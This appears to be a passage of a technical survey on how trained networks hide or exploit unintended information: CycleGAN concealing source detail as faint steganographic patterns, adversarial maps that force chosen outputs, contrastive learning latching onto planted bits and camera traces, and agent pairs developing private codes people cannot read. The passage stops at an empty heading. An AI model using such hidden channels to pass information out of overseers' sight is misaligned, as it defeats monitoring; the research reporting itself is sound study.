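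*SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained decoder with CLIP. The method generates about 5,000 images from one prompt, finds the main directions in which they vary in CLIP's representation, and trains a small add-on to the generator for each direction. CLIP was trained on captioned images and stays fixed, so it cannot adapt to a private code as InfoGAN's decoder can. In a user study, people found the resulting images more useful than the unmodified generator's in 66% of comparisons, and more diverse in 72%. The training loss still ignores the size of each change and compares only its direction with the target direction, so a barely visible change that moved CLIP's representation the right way would score as well as an obvious one.

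## CycleGAN: source images hidden in generated ones

CycleGAN, a method for turning one kind of picture into another, has a decoder that must recover the entire source image from the generated one, whereas InfoGAN's decoder only has to recover a small random code. The generated image often cannot visibly contain everything in the source, and training then produces a faint pattern that encodes the hidden remainder.

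### Translation without pairs

An image translator might turn aerial photographs into street maps, or horses into zebras. Training one is simplest with matched pairs of images, but pairs can be expensive to collect, and for horses and zebras they don't exist. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park et al., 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only two separate collections of images.

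A realism loss alone does not ensure that a generator's output matches its input. Suppose a generator F turns photographs into maps and a GAN discriminator scores how real the maps look. F could draw a convincing map of the wrong town for every photograph, and the maps as a whole would still have the right distribution. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, the number of one-to-one assignments has 2,568 digits, and every assignment gives the same distribution of maps.

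CycleGAN therefore trains a second generator, G, which turns maps into photographs, and requires a round trip to return the original image. Zhu and colleagues compare this to translating a sentence into French and back. The two generators minimize

realism loss of F + realism loss of G + λ × (E‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁)

where x is a photograph, y is a map and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixel values. The bracket is the cycle-consistency loss, and its weight λ was 10 in all their experiments.

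Zhu and colleagues point out that this amounts to training two autoencoders. In one, F is the encoder, G is the decoder, and the internal representation is a map. Reducing the reconstruction error also raises a lower bound on mutual information here, although absolute error corresponds to a Laplace decoder instead of a Gaussian one.

CycleGAN's images were much more convincing than those of earlier methods. When people saw a real and a generated image side by side, they took CycleGAN's image for the real one in 26.8% of trials with aerial photographs and 23.2% with maps. None of the four other unpaired methods exceeded 2.6%. When the researchers removed the cycle loss from a network that labels street scenes, it produced the same labels whatever the photograph showed. But the cycle loss does not determine what the labels mean. CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings,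 which the loss does not penalize if the other generator swaps them back.

### More detail than a map can show

Zhu and colleagues also noticed that the reconstructed images were often close to the originals, even when aerial photographs had been translated into maps and back. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) investigated why in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. Many photographs with different roof colours or tree positions fit the same map, so a perfect one-to-one translation is impossible.

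Suppose a map shows 20 grey roofs, and each real roof has one of eight equally likely colours. Recovering the colours takes 3 bits per roof, or 60 bits in total, so about 10¹⁸ different photographs could correspond to this map. G always produces the same photograph from the same map, so its output can match only one of them.

More generally, the map cannot carry more information about the photograph than the entropy of the generated maps. If F satisfies the realism loss perfectly, its maps have the same distribution as real ones and therefore the same entropy, H(Y). The uncertainty that remains about the photograph is then

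H(X|F(X)) ≥ H(X) − H(Y)

If photographs have more entropy than maps, this is above zero and G cannot recover every photograph. The two losses conflict.

An imperfect discriminator removes the conflict because it lets F produce maps that differ slightly from real ones. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values, each with 256 levels. Changing each value by at most one level could store 196,608 bits, over 3,000 times what the roofs require. The discriminator could in principle learn to detect such changes, but Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, point out that it never compares a real and a generated image with the same content, which makes detection hard.

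### Finding the hidden signal

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs. They then tested it on new photographs, one of which showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the photograph reconstructed from that map had every dot in place. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph, and with other datasets. When the researchers amplified the local contrast of a generated map, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked blank. A real map treated the same way did not show this pattern.

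To find out what kind of signal G was using, they added random noise z to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed:

V = E‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁

Averaged over 50 photographs, V was already close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 levels out of 256, which is too little for a person to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

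Smooth noise, which makes neighbouring pixels brighten or darken together, did little damage. V fell quickly to its minimum once the noise had a spatial correlation of 2 or more (presumably in pixels). G must therefore get most of its information about the photograph from slight differences between nearby pixels, and far less from the broad shapes that a person would recognise as the map.

Another experiment examined how the code combines several details. The researchers took a photograph x of a grass field and edited in a tree at one place to make x′, and at another place to make x″. They recorded how each tree changed the generated map:

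Δ′ = F(x′) − F(x) and Δ″ = F(x″) − F(x)

They then added both changes to the original map. The photograph that G produced from F(x) + Δ′ + Δ″ contained both trees and no unexpected artefacts, although F had never received a photograph with both. This is what a linear code would do. For small changes,

G(F(x) + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ G(F(x)) + dG Δ′ + dG Δ″

where dG is the derivative of G at the map F(x). Each change adds its own tree without disturbing the other. The researchers also scaled the changes up and down and found that the output responded roughly in proportion.

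However, the code is linear only around a particular map. When the researchers added Δ′ to an entirely different map, G did not always draw a tree and sometimes produced artefacts. The signal for one tree also extended far beyond the tree's location, though G could still draw the tree after they masked the distant pixels.

### A chosen photograph from almost any map

The hidden signal can completely override the visible map. Chu and colleagues picked a target photograph x* and an unrelated map y, then adjusted y's pixels by gradient descent to minimize ‖G(y) − x*‖. Starting from almost any map, they could make G produce the target photograph, and the altered map looked the same as the original.

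This is a form of adversarial example, an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give an output the attacker wants. The best-known examples make a classifier mislabel an image. Chu and colleagues noticed that the cycle loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, has nearly the same form as the loss in their attack. The attack searches for a map that makes G produce a particular photograph, while F learns to generate such a map for any photograph. CycleGAN's training can therefore be seen as a continual attack on G.

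G and F are trained on the same cycle loss, which G can lower by becoming more sensitive to F's signal, whereas being fooled does not lower an ordinary classifier's loss. The experiments are consistent with this, since the change needed to make G produce a chosen photograph became smaller during training. Chu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on variational autoencoders, in which the same kind of attack required noticeable changes to the image. They warn that an attacker could exploit this to make CycleGAN output a chosen image.

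### Hiding when there is no need to

Photographs contain more information than maps, so F has to hide some of it in the map if G is to recover the photograph perfectly. But hiding also occurs when the two domains contain similar amounts of information. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another in the same pose and scene, which is close to a one-to-one translation. The model was still very sensitive to faint noise. Training with noise cut its sensitivity from 6.5 to 1.1 and the translation's mean squared error from 32.5 to 22.2.

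Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, found that CycleGAN hid source information in the generated image when the source was the simpler of the two. They used it to turn masks showing the positions of cell nuclei into realistic microscope images. In one severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but the second generator recovered almost the entire mask from it. The image had plenty of room for the missing nuclei. Utz and colleagues suggest that the discriminator penalized the omissions only weakly, if at all, because a microscope image with fewer nuclei still looks real.

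The team wanted to use the images and masks to train a network that finds nuclei. If a mask marks nuclei that the image doesn't show, that network learns from wrong labels.

### Giving the extra information its own channel

Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, to store information the map cannot show. *Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar system. An extra encoder compares the source with its translation and puts the missing information into a separate vector. The second generator receives this vector along with the translated image.

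They tested Augmented CycleGAN on shoes and line drawings of shoes. A drawing does not show colour, so a generator should be able to colour one drawing in many ways. A version of CycleGAN with random inputs but no separate channel did this for real drawings. But when it received a drawing it had made from a photograph, it produced the same shoe for all five random inputs, because the drawing contained hidden colour information. Augmented CycleGAN produced varied shoes from both kinds of drawing. Noise in the drawing also damaged its reconstructions less, which suggests that more of the information was in the separate vector.

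*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies translation between aerial photographs and maps with printed place names. Place names do not appear in a photograph, so the map-to-photograph generator hides them there. The photograph-to-map generator learns to invent names because real maps have them. StegoGAN uses a small network to pick out features without a counterpart in the photograph and sends them through a separate path. It also adds faint noise to the photograph to destroy any hidden copy. Since the photograph-to-map generator receives the names during training, it is under less pressure to invent them.

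On French maps, StegoGAN got 66.1% of pixels right within a tight tolerance, compared with 15.1% for CycleGAN and 54.5% for the best of the other methods. On scans of healthy brains, it produced 1.1 false tumour pixels per 10,000, compared with CycleGAN's 21.9. StegoGAN requires an extra network and two more weights to tune. One of these weights is essential because it penalizes use of the separate path. Without it, the network can send everything through that path and learn little about translation. Removing this penalty raised the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images, from 77 to 271, where lower is better.

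### Noise, filters and a second discriminator

A simpler fix is to damage the hidden signal before the decoder receives it. Bashkirova and colleagues did this by replacing G(F(x)) in the cycle loss with G(F(x) + noise). They also tried a "guess" discriminator, which receives the source image and its reconstruction in random order and learns to identify the reconstruction, and they trained the generators to fool it.

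To measure hiding, they translated video game scenes and aerial photographs into images with a small set of permitted colours. They then changed each pixel to the nearest permitted colour, which removes faint patterns, and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. The error should rise little if the model isn't hiding source information in those patterns.

| | CycleGAN | With noise | With guess discriminator |
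|---|---|---|---|
| Game scenes: rise in error | 27.4 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Game scenes: sensitivity to noise | 447 | 94 | 213 |
| Game scenes: labelling accuracy | 0.226 | 0.240 | 0.237 |
| Aerial photographs: rise in error | 21.8 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| Aerial photographs: sensitivity to noise | 251 | 222 | 235 |
| Aerial photographs: labelling accuracy | 0.233 | 0.242 | 0.241 |

Both repairs considerably reduced hiding but improved accuracy only slightly. A model trained on matched pairs reached 0.404 on the game scenes and 0.301 on the aerial photographs, so hiding was not the main obstacle to a good translation.

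It is unclear why the guess discriminator would help, because a hidden code that allowed a perfect reconstruction would fool it too. Bashkirova and colleagues also reduced the weights on the cycle loss from 10 to between 1 and 2 when they used it, which may account for some of the effect. The model still hid some details, such as road markings. The evidence that adding noise helps is less confounded, at least on the aerial photographs, where the weights stayed at 10.

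Noise makes hiding harder but does not rule it out. The formula for a Gaussian signal in noise, ½ log₂(1 + a²/b²), where a and b are the standard deviations of the signal and the noise, roughly estimates how much information can still get through. The noise in these experiments had a standard deviation of about 8 levels out of 256. A hidden signal with a standard deviation of 1 level would carry only 0.011 bits per colour value, but about 2,200 bits over all 196,608 values. The generator would have to spread each detail over many pixels, which is harder to learn.

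Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, measured a larger benefit. They used correct labels to train a network to label street scenes, and also trained it to rebuild each photograph from the predicted labels, hoping this would improve the labelling. Adding noise to the predicted labels raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions by 5.7 percentage points, to 4.9 points above that of a network without the rebuilding task. Without noise, therefore, the rebuilding task had made the labelling 0.8 points worse.

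Utz and colleagues compared three fixes: noise, an existing denoising network, and their own filter, which removes the highest 50% of spatial frequencies from the image before reconstruction. They trained a nucleus-finding network on each set of generated images and tested it on real ones. On the more varied of two datasets, with a strict criterion for a match, the F1 score (which combines missed nuclei and false detections) rose from 43.3% with plain CycleGAN to 67.4% with the filter and 62.4% with the denoiser. Noise gave 44.5%, with a standard deviation of 36 points over three runs, and the researchers think the noise made training unstable.

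Even with the filter, some nuclei from the original masks were missing from the generated images or appeared in different places. But the recovered masks now showed the same nuclei as the images, so the team used the recovered masks as labels. Blocking the hidden signal made the reconstruction depend on visible content, but it did not force the first generator to draw everything in the source.

### The recovery loss in current methods

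*Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (Park, Efros and colleagues, 2020) replaced the cycle loss with another mutual information objective, in a method called CUT. An encoder has to match each patch of the output to the patch at the same position in the source, and not to other patches of that image. This takes far less information than rebuilding every pixel of the source. Choosing among 256 patches, for instance, requires at most 8 bits. CUT also needs only one generator. For horses and zebras, it reduced FID from CycleGAN's 77.2 to 45.5, time per training step from 0.40 to 0.24 seconds, and memory use from 4.81 to 3.33 gigabytes. But the encoder and generator still learn together, so the loss does not rule out a private code for identifying patches.

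In *UniCycleFlow*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained many of these methods under the same conditions. From aerial photographs to maps, the direction in which CycleGAN has the most information to hide, its FID was 382.6, compared with 82.6 for CUT. In the other direction, the two were almost equal, at 56.2 and 54.3. This pattern is consistent with the cycle loss doing the most harm when the output cannot show everything in the source, but the comparison did not isolate the cause.

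Zhou and colleagues nevertheless kept a cycle loss in their own method, UniCycleFlow, which uses one network to translate in both directions by running a gradual transformation forwards or backwards. Across ten translation tasks, adding the cycle loss to a basic version lowered the average FID from 69.9 to 61.7, and the complete method reached 55.1 with a single step. FID measures realism, so it can't be used to detect a hidden code in the images.

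The cycle loss is also still used in medicine and robotics. *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (2026) uses a modified version to turn CT brain scans into MR scans. *DRHeC* (2026) translates photographs of robots into simulated images, and adds a loss on the robot's outline to keep its shape consistent.

CycleDiffusion, which *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (2026) tests on microscope images of tissue, has no cycle loss. It trains a separate diffusion model for each type of image. To translate an image, the first model converts it into noise by a nearly reversible process, and the second turns that noise into an image of the other type. Running the process backwards approximately recovers the source, so the translated image must still contain most of the source's information, visibly or not. But training neither teaches a decoder to read a faint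 signal nor rewards a generator for producing one. The drawback is that translation takes 400 steps per image, while a GAN needs one.

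## Contrastive image learning with planted random bits

CUT, which matches patches of a translated image to patches of its source, uses contrastive learning. This method trains a network to pick which of many candidates matches a given item. Researchers mostly use it to produce representations, lists of numbers that summarise an image well enough for a simple classifier to recognise what it shows. The training needs no labels, but the network can use anything that identifies the match, including features unrelated to the image's content. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) planted such a feature and set its size in bits, so they could measure how large a shortcut has to be before it displaces everything else.

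### Matching two copies of an image

They worked with SimCLR, a method from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images, 4,096 by default, and make two copies of each. Crop, recolour and blur every copy at random.
2. Pass each copy through an encoder, which produces the representation, and then through a small extra network.
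3. Compare each copy's final vector with those of all the other copies in the batch, and turn the similarities into probabilities.
4. Adjust the networks to raise the probability of the true match.

After training, researchers discard the extra network, freeze the encoder, and fit a linear classifier to the encoder's representations. The classifier's accuracy measures how useful those representations are.

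The loss is a version of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*:

L = −E[log (exp f(x,y) / Σ exp f(x,yⱼ))]

Here x is one copy, y is its match, and the sum runs over N candidates, one of which is y. The function f scores how well two items go together, and it takes the place of the decoder. In SimCLR it is the cosine similarity of the two vectors divided by a constant called the temperature. The loss gives a lower bound on mutual information:

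I(X;Y) ≥ log N − L

L is minus the logarithm of a probability, so it cannot be negative, and the bound cannot exceed log N. For 4,096 candidates, the limit is 12 bits. A SimCLR batch of 4,096 images gives each copy 8,191 candidates, which makes the limit 13 bits. If the two copies share more information than this, the bound stops rising.

Twelve bits could describe the content of an image quite well. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that a label from 1,024 categories carries only 10 bits, while an image may contain thousands. But the loss is equally low for any 12 bits that identify the match.

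### Adding the random bits

Chen, Luo and Li drew a random integer for each image and wrote it in binary. Each bit became an extra channel alongside red, green and blue, with the same value at every pixel. The random cropping and recolouring affected only the colour channels, so both copies of an image had identical bits. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

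On all three datasets, a few planted bits made the features much less useful. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits reduced accuracy to the level of a network that ignores the colour channels. Larger batches did not prevent this, and neither did other contrastive losses or a memory of earlier images. A lower temperature helped slightly, but made the features worse when there were no planted bits.

The limit of log N explains much of this. Suppose a network uses only the planted bits. It can rule out every candidate with different bits, and has to guess among the rest. The average uncertainty that remains is the most that the picture itself can still add to the bound:

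| Planted bits | Most the picture can add, 1,024 candidates (bits) | Most the picture can add, 32,768 candidates (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

With 15 planted bits and 1,024 candidates, about 97% of images have a bit pattern that no other candidate shares. Each additional bit doubles the number of candidates needed to keep the same incentive. Chen, Luo and Li estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

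The incentive to use the picture never quite reaches zero. Van den Oord and colleagues show that the best scoring function does not depend on the number of candidates, so a perfectly trained network would still use the picture to separate candidates with identical bits. But a gain of 0.03 bits provides little incentive to learn visual features, such as what a dog looks like, and the binary channels are far easier to read.

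The planted bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder of the same size, probably because it has to reconstruct the whole image, and encoding a dozen random bits does little to reduce the reconstruction error.

### Large digits and small digits

Real photographs don't have channels of random bits, so Chen, Luo and Li also tested features that compete within a picture. They placed two handwritten digits on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier recognised the fixed-size digit.

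| Width of the other digit (pixels) | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 | 24.9% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| 80 | 20.3% | 39.9% | 99.0% |

At the higher temperature, SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit once the other was 60 pixels wide, since even an untrained network reached about 17% accuracy. Accuracy on the larger digit never fell below 97.7%. SimCLR still scored about 99% after training on canvases with eight digits of equal size, so crowding does not explain its poor result on the small digit.

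In another test, the researchers overlaid handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs. As they increased the number of different digits, SimCLR's features got better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. A network trained with object labels was barely affected.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that better optimisation does not necessarily solve the problem. In their model, several independent features determine each image. For any one feature, an encoder that ignores it and an encoder that distinguishes all its values can both minimise the loss, even with infinitely many candidates. They also trained 33 encoders, with various settings, on images that combined ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to recognise colour better but shape and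 texture worse.

### The same information, different features

If a low loss does not guarantee good features, something else must explain why contrastive learning often works. Tschannen and colleagues had already trained invertible networks whose features improved while the true mutual information stayed constant, which suggested that the explanation lies in the choice of networks and estimators.

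Tschannen and colleagues then varied the scoring function. A more flexible function can only tighten the bound, so it should also give better features if mutual information determines their quality. They compared a simple product of the two vectors, weighted by a learned matrix, with two kinds of neural network. With an estimator that has no log N limit, the most flexible network gave the tightest bound, but its features were barely better than raw pixels. The simple product gave the loosest bound and the best features.

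Next they compared a convolutional encoder with a fully connected one, both trained to the same value of the bound, either 2 or 4 nats. The convolutional encoder's features were clearly better, although the two encoders did equally well when trained with labels. Chen, Luo and Li's ordinary ImageNet results also show how little the size of the bound matters. Raising the batch size from 512 to 2,048 images raised the bound's limit by 2 bits, but accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 71.3% in their longest runs with a three-layer extra network.

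Tschannen and colleagues suggest thinking of contrastive learning as metric learning, which places matching items close together and others further apart. A simple score then helps because it can identify the match only if the encoder arranges images in an orderly way, which also helps a linear classifier. A flexible score can identify the match even in a disorderly representation, so training pushes the encoder less towards an orderly one. On this view, the benefit comes from the encoder, the simplicity of the score and the choice of which items count as a match.

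### How much information samples can certify

The log N limit may look like a defect of InfoNCE that a better estimator could fix. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that every estimator with a general guarantee has a similar limit. Suppose a procedure takes N samples and returns a number B. Suppose also that, whatever distribution the samples come from, B is no larger than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for N of 50 or more, with probability at least 0.96,

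B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

For a million samples, this is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 9 × 10¹³ samples.

The proof relies on how little samples reveal about values that have not appeared yet. If a million draws are all different, the source might have endlessly many values or only a hundred trillion, because repeats would be very unlikely either way. A source with a hundred trillion values has an entropy of at most 32.2 nats, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A procedure that has to be right for both sources therefore cannot report much more than 32.2 nats.

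The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee from samples, but not how much information a representation contains or whether training can increase it. Training needs only a useful direction for improvement. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information as the difference between two estimated entropies. This estimator has no guarantee, but it beat existing lower bounds in their tests on artificial data. The theorem also assumes that nothing is known about the distribution. When a program draws the code itself, as in robot skill learning, the code's entropy is known and the limit does not apply.

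In contrastive learning, a high score therefore does not guarantee a rich representation. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* cites this limit as a reason to replace the KL divergence. But a different measure would not by itself stop a network from relying on planted bits.

### Removing the shortcut

Researchers mostly alter the copies so that the shortcut no longer identifies the match. Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell images apart. Random recolouring makes this cue unreliable. Increasing its strength from one-eighth to full raised SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur raised it to 64.5%. The same changes lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.4%. The recolouring therefore seems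 to help SimCLR by removing a shortcut rather than by improving training data in general.

*Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) reports that removing the recolouring lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 22.2 percentage points, but lowered that of the paper's own method, BYOL, by only 9.1. BYOL trains a network to predict the representation of one copy from that of the other and needs no non-matching candidates. But Chen, Luo and Li found in preliminary tests that planted bits damaged BYOL's features too.

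A shortcut can also come from splitting training across processors. SimCLR's encoder rescales its internal values using averages over a group of images, and each processor normally computes its own averages. Both copies of an image were on the same processor, so these averages could help identify the match. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues prevented this by computing the averages across all processors.

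All these repairs require someone to notice the shortcut first, much as the x-y prior requires someone to know that a robot's position matters. The same is true of another repair, changing the wrong candidates. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on speech to pick out what came next in a recording. A linear classifier recognised 57.3% of speech sounds from the features when the wrong candidates came from other recordings by various speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker, presumably because the network could no longer pick out the right candidate by voice. The features improved even though the candidates were no longer independent samples, which Tschannen and colleagues show makes InfoNCE invalid as a lower bound on mutual information.

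Robinson and colleagues found that harder candidates improved the features for shape and texture but worsened those for colour. If all the candidates have the same colour, colour does not help to find the match, so the encoder is not trained to represent it. Robinson and colleagues instead subtract a small amount from the similarity of the true match and add it to the similarities of the others. They average the resulting loss with the ordinary one, so that the encoder has to learn additional features while keeping the old ones. This improved the features for colour, shape and texture together, but raised accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet only from 80.4% to 81.1%.

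Other repairs add a second task. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) combines contrastive with predictive learning, and *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes later work that trains a network to reconstruct part of its input. A reconstruction task rewards the network for encoding information that the contrastive loss no longer rewards.

### Camera traces and report wording in current models

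Many current image encoders learn from captions. CLIP, the best known of them, learns to match each image to its caption among all the captions in the batch. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) studies planted shortcuts in this kind of training. According to *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025), those shortcuts had much the same effect as the random bits, with the contrastive loss often reinforcing the simplest available features and neglecting other useful information.

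Widely used models also contain shortcuts that nobody planted. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders for traces of how a camera took an image and how software processed it. A linear classifier could identify the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing from some image-text models' representations with more than 80% accuracy, though people often cannot see these differences. Encoders trained on altered copies of images generally retained the least of these traces.

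These traces can interfere with recognition. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph to search for the other. One encoder's nearly perfect results fell below 85% when every wrong candidate came from the same type of camera as the query.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to correlations in the training data. Football photographs, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so focal length helps predict the caption. They trained encoders with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million images. When camera settings correlated more strongly with caption topics, camera differences interfered more with recognition and the features were less accurate. Networks trained on ordinary class labels also learned such traces, so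 the contrastive loss is not the only cause. For one of those networks, adding recolouring, greyscale conversion and blur reduced the traces and raised accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%.

Planted bits displace the content because they are easier to learn, but *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) describes a shortcut that appears after a model has learned the content. Many X-rays show the same finding, and their reports describe it in different words, but CLIP's loss treats only the original report as correct. If each X-ray in a batch of 4,096 showed one of eight equally common findings, recognizing the finding perfectly would supply 3 of the 12 bits needed to identify its report. The model can get the other 9 only from details such as the report's wording, the order of its sentences or markers at the edge of the image.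 Learning these details separates images that show the same finding, which makes them harder to find with a plain description of that finding.

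## Private codes between trained agents

Contrastive learning becomes a communication game when one network receives an item and sends a few symbols to another network, which must use them to pick out the item. The networks usually learn to communicate, but often in a code that only those two can decode, rather than in something like the words researchers had hoped for.

### The referential game

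In a referential game, a speaker sends a message about one image and a listener has to pick that image from several. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had two neural networks play a simple version:

1. The program draws photographs of two different kinds of object, such as a cat and a car, and makes one of them the target.
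2. The speaker receives both photographs, knows which is the target, and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.
3. The listener receives the symbol and the two photographs in random order, and picks one.
4. Both networks earn 1 point if the listener is right and nothing otherwise, and reinforcement learning adjusts them to earn more.

The symbols mean nothing at the start. After training, every pair of networks succeeded in at least 99% of test rounds.

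Rewarding the listener's success also rewards information in the message. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, prove this for a game in which the listener reads a message m and assigns a probability ρ(x|m) to every possible object x. Both networks are trained to raise the average of log ρ(x|m). Adding the constant H(X) to this average gives Barber and Agakov's bound, with the listener as the decoder. If the listener interprets the messages optimally, the speaker can improve only by increasing the mutual information between object and message. They also extend the result to games in which the listener chooses among candidates and to rewards for correct picks.

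With two photographs, the message only has to identify the target, which takes 1 bit. One of the two speaker designs that Lazaridou and colleagues tried used only two symbols even when 100 were available.

The other design used more symbols. To check whether these stood for kinds of objects, the researchers grouped objects that usually received the same symbol and compared the groups with 20 categories, such as mammals and weapons. At best, 46% of objects belonged to the most common category in their group, compared with 19% expected by chance. The researchers took this as a sign that the symbols captured general properties of objects.

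### Agents that communicate about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated the experiment with 463 kinds of object, 100 symbols and 100 random starting points, and came to a different conclusion. The agents received each photograph as a vector of 4,096 numbers from a network already trained to recognise objects and, as in the original, did not receive the pixels.

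The researchers trained agents on two games. In the same-image game, the speaker and listener receive the same two photographs. In the different-image game, they receive different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so if the target is a dog, each sees a different dog. Lazaridou and colleagues had introduced this second game to encourage more general meanings. Of the 100 pairs of agents, 96 learned the same-image game and only 19 learned the different-image game.

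Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the best pair from each game on both games and on noise, where random numbers replaced the photographs' vectors. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Trained on | Same images | Different images | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-image game | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different-image game | 98% | 83% | 87% |

A listener that is right 95% of the time must receive at least 0.71 of the possible 1 bit. Noise contains no objects such as dogs or cars, so a code that named objects could not have described it.

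However, a code based on comparing low-level properties would work. Suppose, for example, that both agents measure the brightness of each image. The speaker sends one symbol if the target is the brighter image and another if it is the darker one. The listener makes the same comparison and picks accordingly. This conveys the full bit for any two images that differ in brightness, even if neither depicts anything.

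The noise test is not conclusive by itself, because the number might measure something meaningful, such as how animal-like a photograph is, and two random vectors would still differ on that measure. But a meaningful code should also work when the speaker and listener see different photographs of the same objects, and in that test the first pair's success fell from 100% to 72%. Much of the pair's code must therefore have depended on details of the particular photographs. The remaining success above 50% fits the weak link between symbols and categories in the 2016 experiment.

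Bouchacourt and Baroni also found that the agents' internal representations came to agree with each other as they moved away from what the photographs show. They measured how similar each pair of test images was in the speaker's representation, in the listener's, and in the original vectors. In the same-image game, the speaker's and listener's similarities had a rank correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with those of the original vectors. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original vectors and −0.27 in the speaker. For a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

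In a final test, swapping which of two noise vectors was the target changed the speaker's most likely symbol more than 99% of the time. The researchers infer that the speaker compares the two inputs instead of describing one of them. But a speaker that described only some low-level property of the target would usually change its symbol too. Keeping the target and replacing the other vector would have been a more direct test.

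### Why the game does not favour objects

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) prove in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that a code can be optimal for picking out an input from a set of candidates even if it gives the same message to unrelated inputs. Assigning inputs to messages at random can be optimal, as long as the listener knows the assignment.

For example, suppose four equally likely images differ only in one number, which is 0, 1, 10 or 11, and the speaker has two messages. A sensible code uses one message for 0 and 1 and the other for 10 and 11, while a strange code pairs 0 with 11 and 1 with 10. Both carry 1 bit. If the program draws the target and one other candidate independently, the listener is right 75% of the time with either code, because half the time both candidates fit the message and the listener has to guess.

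The codes perform differently if the listener has to estimate the number and is penalized by the squared error. With the sensible code, its best estimates are 0.5 and 10.5, and the average squared error is 0.25. With the strange code, its best estimate is 5.5 after either message, and the average squared error is 25.25, the same as with no message at all. Under mild assumptions, inputs that share a message in any optimal code for this reconstruction task are closer together than average.

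This guarantee is useful only when there are fewer messages than inputs. If every input can have its own message, any code that gives each input a different one meets the condition, and CycleGAN's maps can hold a separate hidden signal for every photograph. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a person could read the messages.

Lazaridou and colleagues had tried a more direct remedy in 2016. They alternated the game with ordinary training in labelling images, using the same symbols for both. The share of objects that belonged to the most common category in their group rose to 70%, and the agents still communicated perfectly. The researchers then trained a speaker this way on a different set of images, few of which showed anything it had learned to label. It used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, for example. People who saw two of these images and the speaker's word picked the right image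 68% of the time.

### Drift away from English

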